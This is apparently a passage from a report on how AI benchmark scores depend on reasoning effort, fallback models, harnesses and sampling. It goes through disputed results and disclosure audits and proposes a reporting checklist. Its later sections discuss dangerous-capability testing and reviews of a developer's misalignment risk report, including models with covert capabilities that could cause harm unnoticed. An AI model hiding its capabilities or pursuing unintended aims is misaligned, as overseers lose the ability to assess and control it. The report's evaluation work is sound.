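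Artificial Analysis also publishes the effort levels of the models that mark the answers. For AA-Briefcase, a test of office work that makes up 15% of the index, the judges for the marking criteria are Claude Opus 4.8 at max effort and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort. Grayzel's experiment showed that a judge's effort level can change its marks considerably, so a score from a model judge is hard to interpret without that setting.

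### When another model finishes the task

Some recent labels refer to a second model. Anthropic releases its largest model in two forms, Fable and Mythos, and Fable has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. A tester can have another Claude model take over when the safeguards stop Fable. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* therefore labels the top entry on the Intelligence Index "Max, Default Fallback". That entry scored 65 and cost $26.54 per task.

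Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows how much the second model can contribute. Vals AI, another independent tester, ran Fable 5.1 at max effort and temperature 1.0, with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. It then recalculated each score with every task that used a fallback counted as a failure:

| Benchmark | With fallback | Fallback tasks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% |
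| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% |
| SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |

On Terminal-Bench, a fallback took part in 23 of 267 runs, and the drop implies that 16 of those succeeded. On SRE Bench, it took part in 195 of 262. Fable ran alone in the other 67 and succeeded in 28, or 42%. The same SRE Bench runs could therefore give a score of 23%, 11% or 42%, depending on how Vals AI treated refusals. The 42% covers only tasks that Fable agreed to do, which may have been easier or harder than the rest, so it doesn't measure Fable's skill on the whole benchmark. OpenAI avoided some refusals by using results from Mythos for its "Fable" figures on ExploitGym and on a test of locating items on a screen.

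Other leaderboards label their entries less consistently. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (June 2026) ranked five models on a software benchmark. Fable 5 led with 65.5%, but its entry had no effort label. Opus 4.8 (High) followed with 45.3%, then GPT-5.3 Codex (High) with 41.5%, Opus 4.7 (Max) with 41.3% and GPT-5.5 (xHigh) with 40.8%. Each score had a margin of error of more than six points, so Fable's lead is clear but the order of the other four is not.

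The "High" beside Opus 4.8 is also ambiguous, because thinking is off by default for that model even at high effort. If Mercor kept the defaults for both settings, it compared Opus 4.8 without a thinking phase to other models that had one.

### Checking developers' scores from outside

Epoch AI, a research group, and ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, both put the effort level or thinking budget in a model's name, much as Artificial Analysis does. ARC Prize also plots each configuration's score against its cost per task, so readers can see when a higher score came from a far more expensive run, even if two providers use "high" differently. Epoch AI focuses on whether published scores can be repeated. It compares developers' GPQA Diamond scores with those from its own standardized runs, which it treats as a strong estimate of a model's true accuracy.

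Such checks can reveal a discrepancy without revealing its cause. A user on Google's developer forum started the thread *GPQA-Diamond Benchmark Results* because Google had reported 82.8% and 86.4% for two Gemini models, while Artificial Analysis and the user's own tests got scores 3 to 4 points lower. The user wondered whether Google had used a different prompt, given the models access to tools or picked the best of several attempts.

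Chance is another possible explanation, but a weaker one because two models fell short in two separate tests. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score near 85% has a standard error of up to 2.5 points on a single run, and one gap of three points would be unremarkable. A published configuration would have let the user test the other explanations directly.

### What papers disclose

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began a similar search after finding two reports that gave the same model scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified. The reports had used different harnesses, one of which had changed in the meantime, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi couldn't decide which figure to cite. So in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, they audited the papers that had introduced twelve well-known benchmarks, including eight that test agents and four older sets of questions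 or programming problems.

One auditor read each paper and its public code repository once. The auditor gave 0 for information that was absent, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 1 for full disclosure in each of five fields, then averaged the fields that applied:

| Field | Eight agent benchmarks | Four older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Which benchmark, version, subset and marking software | 0.56 | 1.00 |
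| Harness | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings (model, sampling, attempts and so on) | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent papers reported the tokens, money or time used to run the models. None identified the exact software environment either, because the papers used names that could later point to a changed version. The original SWE-bench paper scored only 0.20. It stated that the model always chose its most likely token and made one attempt per problem, but not when the runs took place or what software ran its open model.

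The agent papers' lower average comes from fields other than the harness field, above all cost and the identity of the benchmark. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness field, which applies only to agents, pulls the average down, but based on their own table, removing that field would lower the average slightly, to 0.36.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi call the audit a pilot and say a second auditor could reasonably change two or three of the scores. For two papers, the auditor worked from the abstract and the repository because the web version failed to load. AgentBench got full marks for inference settings even though it lacked a random seed and the date of the runs, which they describe as a borderline call.

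A more important limit is that the audit hardly covers reasoning settings. The suggested reporting template has entries for temperature, output tokens, seed and attempts per task, but none for effort level or thinking budget, so a new paper could fill in every line without revealing whether the model reasoned. Nearly all twelve papers came out before providers offered such settings, so the average of 0.38 can't show how often current papers omit them.

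Recent papers differ widely in how they set and report reasoning effort. The benchmark ArgGYM covers 18 models in 42 stated configurations, so a reader can see which results belong to the same model at different settings. Game2Real-Bench, from October 2026, left the reasoning setting unspecified in its main run, so the providers' defaults applied. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore reasoned, and Gemma 4, an open model from Google, did not. Any gap between their scores reflects a difference in settings as well as a difference between the models. FinancialAuditBench falls between the two papers. It states a level for every model, but ran one model at high and the other ten at medium.

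Reading papers can show how often a setting is missing, but finding out how much that setting changed a score requires another run. In the experiments described earlier, Sol gained about ten points from reasoning when it had to click on the right part of a screen, while GPT-5 gained nothing from higher effort on web research. If both results had been published without an effort level, an audit would have counted the two omissions the same way, even though the setting affected only Sol's score.

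### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

Unstated or mismatched settings have led to several public disputes. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, while earlier models had solved about 2%. Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, said then that the result came from aggressive test-time compute settings. When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch AI, which had built the benchmark, measured a score of about 10%.

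Many readers took this as evidence that the first figure had been inflated, but Epoch AI offered other possible explanations. OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more compute, and it had tested on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. The model was also different. OpenAI acknowledged that it had tuned the released o3 for speed and everyday use.

The question set can explain only part of the drop. OpenAI's score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If the later set kept those problems and added 110 that the December model would have failed, that model would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%. The remaining drop to 10% would have to come from the model, the compute, the harness or chance. Nobody outside OpenAI could separate these causes, because the company never released the December version.

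Current models score far above both numbers. OpenAI lists Astra at 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, and now prints the benchmark's version beside the score.

### OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI

The same announcement included results on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other. ARC Prize tested o3 at two levels of compute. With 6 samples per puzzle it scored 75.7%, and with 1,024 samples, about 172 times the compute, it scored 87.5%. ARC Prize published both scores and the number of samples, so readers could see from the start that the setting changed the same model's score on the same puzzles by about 12 points.

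When the public version arrived in April 2025, ARC Prize tested it again on the first ARC-AGI set. The model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. ARC Prize didn't publish a score for high effort because too many requests failed to return an answer. The effort level again made a 12-point difference, but even the higher score was almost 23 points below the lower one from December.

Most of that remaining gap probably has little to do with effort labels. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different, smaller model, and that it had not trained this version directly on ARC-AGI data. OpenAI had trained the December version on part of the benchmark's public training set. ARC Prize now calls the earlier system "o3-preview", which keeps readers from treating the two as one model at different settings. The released version also used less compute than either December run, so the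 setting may also account for some of the 23 points.

The puzzles that caused the argument no longer distinguish the best models from one another. In OpenAI's launch table, Astra scores 98.5% on the first ARC-AGI set and 95.0% on the second.

### xAI's Grok 3 chart

In February 2025, xAI launched Grok 3 with a chart that placed it above OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort on that year's AIME. Grok 3's top score of 93.3% came from taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem. The chart showed o3-mini's single-answer score but left out its most-common-answer score. OpenAI employees objected, since Grok 3's single-answer score was below o3-mini's. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts.

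The exam and both models were the same under the two ways of counting, so the configuration accounts for the whole reversal. A vote of this size can easily raise a score by more than the gap between two leading models, as OpenAI's results for o1 had shown a few months earlier.

Some developers now state that their single-attempt scores exclude majority voting and parallel attempts. Google defines "single attempt" this way in its evaluation notes for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

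## Guidance and risk assessment: which setting to measure and what to state

An accurate score can still mislead if it comes from a setting that doesn't fit the reader's question, so a tester has to know who will use the result, and for what, before choosing a setting. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the same advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), a best-practice document for outside organisations that test models. The Network has ten members, including the US, the UK, Japan and the European Union.

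### Matching the setting to the question

Someone who wants to know what ordinary users get should test the default setting in the product those users have. A chat app and an API can have different defaults, so a score from the API may not reflect what app users get. The Network adds that the prompts, the style of the exchange and the difficulty of the tasks should also be close to real use.

Users also care whether a model succeeds reliably, which an average doesn't show. Suppose two agents both average 70% on 100 tasks. One always solves the same 70. The other has a 70% chance on every task, so it would solve only about 17 of the 100 five times in a row (0.7⁵ is 0.17). Users can learn which 30 tasks the first agent fails, but they can't fully trust the second with any task. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, describes tests of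 14 models with five runs per task. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability barely improved. A test of the default setting should therefore run each task several times and report how much the results varied on each.

A buyer needs scores at several effort levels, with prices. The audit experiment with GPT-6 Astra shows how to use them. The expected cost of a workpaper is

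cost of the run + (1 − pass rate) × cost of dealing with a failure

With the pass rates and prices that Huang and colleagues measured, the cheapest effort level depends on what a failure costs the buyer:

| Cost of dealing with a failed workpaper | Cheapest effort level |
|---|---|
| Less than $8.20 | Low |
| $8.20 to $8.90 | Medium |
| $8.90 to $11.70 | High |
| $11.70 to $32.40 | Xhigh |
| More than $32.40 | Max |

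If an accountant has to redo each failed workpaper, each failure will usually cost well over $32, so max would be the cheapest setting overall even though each run costs the most. Medium, Astra's default, is the best choice only within a 70-cent range of failure costs. The calculation assumes that the buyer notices every failure. An unnoticed error in an audit could cost far more, which would favour max further.

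To find out the most a model can do, a tester has to try several effort levels and token budgets, and improve the prompts, tools and harness. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists options such as prompts that encourage planning, access to a command line or the internet, and several copies of the model that criticise one another's work. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. Testing a model only at max effort with a bare prompt therefore may not show the most it can do.

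Developers who read a model's reasoning to catch harmful plans also need to know how much it can work out without writing anything. People or software can inspect the steps a model writes down, as Nwadike and colleagues emphasise, but not the steps inside its layers. Greenblatt's measurements address this question, but an ordinary reasoning-off run doesn't, because it allows visible working. The tester has to make the model answer immediately, then look for its best score under that restriction, for instance by adding filler text.

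Reading the reasoning is also useful only if the written steps led to the answer. Nwadike and colleagues therefore want evaluators to check that the steps are faithful as well as logically valid.

### Why weak settings are unsafe in danger tests

A company that tests for a dangerous ability often sets a threshold above which it will add safeguards or delay the release. Suppose the threshold is solving 20% of a set of attack tasks. If the model scores 25% at low effort, it is over the threshold, whatever it might score at other settings. If it scores 5%, the company learns much less, because the model's ceiling could be 5% or 50%. Leaving chance aside, the only error a weak setting can cause is clearing a model that is over the threshold.

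GPT-5.6 Luna's results on the Rails tickets show how large this error could be. If those tickets had been attack tasks, a test at default effort would have given a score of zero to a model that exceeded the threshold at max effort.

Incentives can make this error more likely. A developer benefits from high scores in a launch announcement, so it has good reason to choose a strong setting. In a danger test, a low score can lead to an earlier release and fewer restrictions, and weak settings are also cheaper to run. Even an honest tester can make the error by leaving the default in place and stopping once the score looks reassuring.

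A test can also involve more skill and resources than a real attacker has. AISI uses elicitation experiments to estimate what different malicious users could achieve, since they vary in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. A result that took 10,000 attempts and an expert to check them is weak evidence of what an amateur could do alone. But anyone can choose max effort from a menu, and AISI's cybersecurity runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost only about $10 each on average, so leaving out settings like these could understate what an attacker could do.

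This problem occurs in practice. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, held a workshop in July 2026 with nearly 200 people from AI companies, universities, governments and safety groups. Its summary, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), lists evaluations "run at a fraction of real deployment compute" among the ways current measurements fall short.

Even a demanding test may not establish an upper limit. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. METR concluded that it couldn't put an upper bound on Mythos 5 with these tasks and would need more hard ones. It still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks,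 but it based this judgment on past trends and information from Anthropic as well as its own tests. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities a model needs for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### A risk assessment that depends on limited abilities

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how such measurements fit into a larger argument. One part concerns misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the abilities a model would need to do harm unnoticed. It then addresses how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic acknowledges that the models might have stronger covert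 capabilities than it believes.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR published a *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

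METR's review matters here because it depended heavily on capability measurements. If a model can't do something, it can't cause harm that way, whatever its aims and however weak the safeguards. But that argument holds only if the tests used settings strong enough to reveal the ability. Underestimating the models' abilities would have mattered less if METR had also been able to rely on the safeguards. Nothing in the review suggests that Anthropic had tested its models at the wrong reasoning setting.

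Outside reviewers also depend on what the developer tells them. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background information and on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, too little time to repeat 212 benchmarks at several effort levels. Such a reviewer can judge whether a low score is good evidence of low capability only if the developer states the configuration used.

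In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic doesn't judge that threshold by a single benchmark, but when a model is that close to it, a ten-point gain from a higher effort level could change the conclusion.

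### What official documents ask for

The most direct instruction on reasoning settings is in the Network's document, which says that evaluators should report reasoning effort alongside their results and set it according to the purpose of the test. According to the document, higher effort generally improves performance at a higher cost, and the size of this effect depends on the subject.

The Network also tells evaluators to tune the effort level, the prompt and other choices on different questions from those used for the final score. It considers failure to do so one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. Using separate questions removes the upward bias that comes from reporting the best of several results. As a starting point, the Network suggests 2 to 5 questions for exploring by hand, 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final score.

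On a benchmark of 200 questions, that split leaves only 40 to 60 for the final score. For a model that scores 70%, the standard error would be 6 to 7 points, compared with 3.2 on all 200. That is a large loss of precision for choosing among five effort levels. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of tuning questions usually matters more. A tester could reasonably tune on 50 questions and keep 150, which gives a standard error of 3.7 points. With so few tuning questions, the tester might pick the second-best level, but this is most likely when the two best levels have similar scores, so it would lower the final score only slightly.

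The document does not cover tests of agents, although the Network says many of its practices apply to them too. It therefore gives no rule for the total token budget, which greatly affected results in AISI's experiments. An evaluator could also satisfy the document's instruction on effort by writing "high", even though that word means different amounts of reasoning on different models.

The Network builds on NIST AI 800-2, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Center released it as a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The Network was still citing that draft in July.

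According to the Princeton comment, the draft has four principles for designing a test: comparability, external validity, cost control and "performance optimization", its term for elicitation. The draft says evaluators should document their settings, consider publishing results for individual questions, and qualify their claims. Smith (2026) adds in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that they should give confidence intervals or standard errors. The draft also notes that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". In a test for dangerous abilities, the worst case is the model's best performance, so a score averaged over ordinary settings is the wrong one to use.

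According to the Network, Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it reflects the model's ability rather than a fault in the test, and externally valid if it carries over to real conditions. Reasoning settings affect all three requirements. If a token limit cuts off answers and the software marks them wrong, the score partly reflects a fault in the test. A score with reasoning off may not carry over to users who turn reasoning on. Another tester can't reproduce a run without knowing its effort level.

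AISI wrote its elicitation protocol to standardise experiments by its own researchers. Its checklist covers choosing a baseline, running a pilot study and preventing data leaks. Researchers also share the techniques that failed, so that colleagues don't repeat them. Publishing failures would help outside readers too. If a tester reports that twelve other prompts and two larger budgets did no better, readers have evidence about the model's ceiling that the best score alone can't provide.

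None of these four documents is binding in itself. NIST's draft is voluntary, the Network offers advice, AISI's checklist is for its own staff, and companies can choose whether to sign the EU's Code. However, the EU's AI Act is law. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and following the Code is one way for a company to show that it complies.

### What to state with a score

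The experiments in earlier sections and the official guidance together support a minimum statement of ten items. Most take only a few words.

| Item | Reason for stating it |
|---|---|
| Model version and provider | Developers update models under the same name. Different hosts can also run the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision, which the Network warns can change its abilities. |
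| Reasoning setting, and whether the tester set it explicitly | Defaults range from no reasoning to max effort, and they change between versions. |
| Reasoning tokens used | A label or budget doesn't show how much the model reasoned. In *ReasonLab*, models left most of their budgets unused. |
| Output limit, and share of answers cut off | Software usually marks an unfinished answer wrong, which can make a token shortage look like a lack of ability. |
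| Sampling settings | They can change when the tester turns reasoning on or off. The Network notes that answers vary even at temperature zero. |
| Tools and harness | Search, code execution or a better harness can raise a score at the same effort level. |
| Attempts and scoring rule | An average over single attempts, a majority vote and pass@k measure different things. |
| Total budget and cost | An agent can run out of tokens, time or money before it finishes. Buyers also need the price. |
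| Date of the test | Providers can change what a setting does without changing its name. |
| Whether the score was still rising | If it was, a larger budget or higher effort level would probably have given a better result. |

For a model with safety filters, the statement should also give the share of tasks that the model refused or that a fallback model completed. More than half of Fable 5.1's score on SRE Bench came from tasks that used a fallback.

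Here is an invented example of the kind of sentence that often appears in announcements and news stories: "Larch 2 gets 61% on QuarryMath with reasoning." A complete version would be:

> Larch 2, version 2026-10-14, scored 61% on the 250 questions of QuarryMath 1.2, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The testers used the developer's API from 3 to 5 November 2026 and explicitly set effort to high, the second-highest of four levels, because their customers use that level. They kept the default sampling settings, gave the model no tools, and ran the test with version 0.9 of their own harness. The score is the average of four single-call attempts per question, marked by exact match with the answer key. The model averaged 11,400 reasoning tokens per attempt. The limit was 32,000 output tokens, and the 6% of attempts that reached it without an answer counted as wrong. The 1,000 attempts cost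 $310. On 150 other questions, the model scored 49% at medium effort, 60% at high and 68% at max, so its score was still rising with effort at the level used here.

From this, a reader can tell that 61% is probably not the model's ceiling, because max effort did clearly better on the other questions. The token limit lowered the score by at most 6 points, since the score would have been 67% even if every unfinished attempt had been correct. Each attempt cost 31 cents. If a rival developer reports 65% for its own model, the reader knows to check whether that score used max effort and whether it counts one attempt or the best of several.

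The short version can still be the headline if it links to the full statement. If only a few words fit beside the number, the effort level and the number of attempts are probably the most useful, as in "61% (high effort, average of four attempts)".

### Objections

Testing at several levels costs more than testing at one. At the average prices in the audit experiment, running Astra 360 times at each of five effort levels cost about $7,600, while max effort alone cost about $3,000. The difference matters to a developer with 200 benchmarks or a small organisation with one grant. The Network accepts that outside evaluators may have to set priorities and says that which items should come first is still an open question.

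A tester often doesn't need to run every effort level. In a test for dangerous capabilities, it makes sense to start with a cheap, low-effort setting, because a score above the threshold there makes further runs unnecessary. If the score is below the threshold, the tester can go straight to the highest level and try the middle ones only if the result is close. In the audit experiment, running only low and max would have cost about $3,500, less than half the cost of running all five levels. For agents, a single set of long runs can also be used to estimate roughly how capable the model is at every smaller budget.

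Testers who can't afford to run a model at several effort levels still have no reason to leave out the settings they used. They already know the effort level, token limit and harness behind a score, and most providers return token counts with each response. A result from a single effort level is still useful if the conclusion is limited to that level. For example, a test at medium effort can show that the model failed the tasks at that setting, but not that it is incapable of doing them.

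Default scores are appropriate for questions about ordinary use, because most people use the defaults. A score at max effort could describe a service that is slower and more expensive than most customers would choose. But providers set the default and can change it at any time, as OpenAI and Anthropic both have. Someone with a hard problem or someone planning an attack can also raise the effort level. A publisher who reports default scores should therefore name the level and avoid calling the result the model's limit.

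Running two models at the same effort level also does not give them the same amount of computation. On the Artificial Analysis index, Gemini 4 Argon generated more than twice as many tokens per task as GPT-6 Astra when each ran at its top level. Giving both models the same number of tokens would not equalize computation either, because a large model does more computation per token than a small one. Price is no better a measure, since it includes the provider's profit or discount, such as Google's launch offer on Argon.

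The best basis for comparing models depends on the question, because no single adjustment makes two runs equal in every respect. A buyer can compare models at the same price per task, and a researcher studying how efficiently models reason can compare them at the same number of tokens. In a test for dangerous capabilities, each model should run at its strongest setting, even if one uses ten times as much computation as another. Reporting the effort level, tokens and cost together lets readers make the comparison they need.

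The last objection concerns fairness. If testers adjust the prompt and settings separately for each model, a higher score may reflect better tuning instead of a better model. A developer usually knows its own model best and wants it to score well. OpenAI, for example, gave Astra an extra instruction on FrontierCode that the other models apparently did not receive.

Using the same prompt and settings for every model can put some models at a disadvantage. In *PointerBench*, Qwen3.6 Flash failed nearly every task, mainly because it used a different coordinate scale from the one in the shared prompt. Its score was therefore a poor measure of whether it could find the right place on a screen.

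The Network deals with this by separating how a model produces its answers from how the tester marks them. The marking should be the same for every model. Whether the prompts and settings should also be the same depends on what the tester wants to learn, since testing a model with a prompt that doesn't suit it shows little about what it could do with a better one.

Testers can also make the tuning fair by trying the same number of configurations for each model, with the same tuning questions and spending limit. Otherwise, a developer who tries ten configurations of its own model and one of a rival's gets ten chances at a lucky score. If the budget allows, the most informative report gives two scores per model, one from a common configuration and one from the best configuration found for that model. If the same model comes first on both, the choice of settings probably doesn't explain its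 lead. If different models come first, the ranking depends on the tuning, which a single score per model would have hidden.
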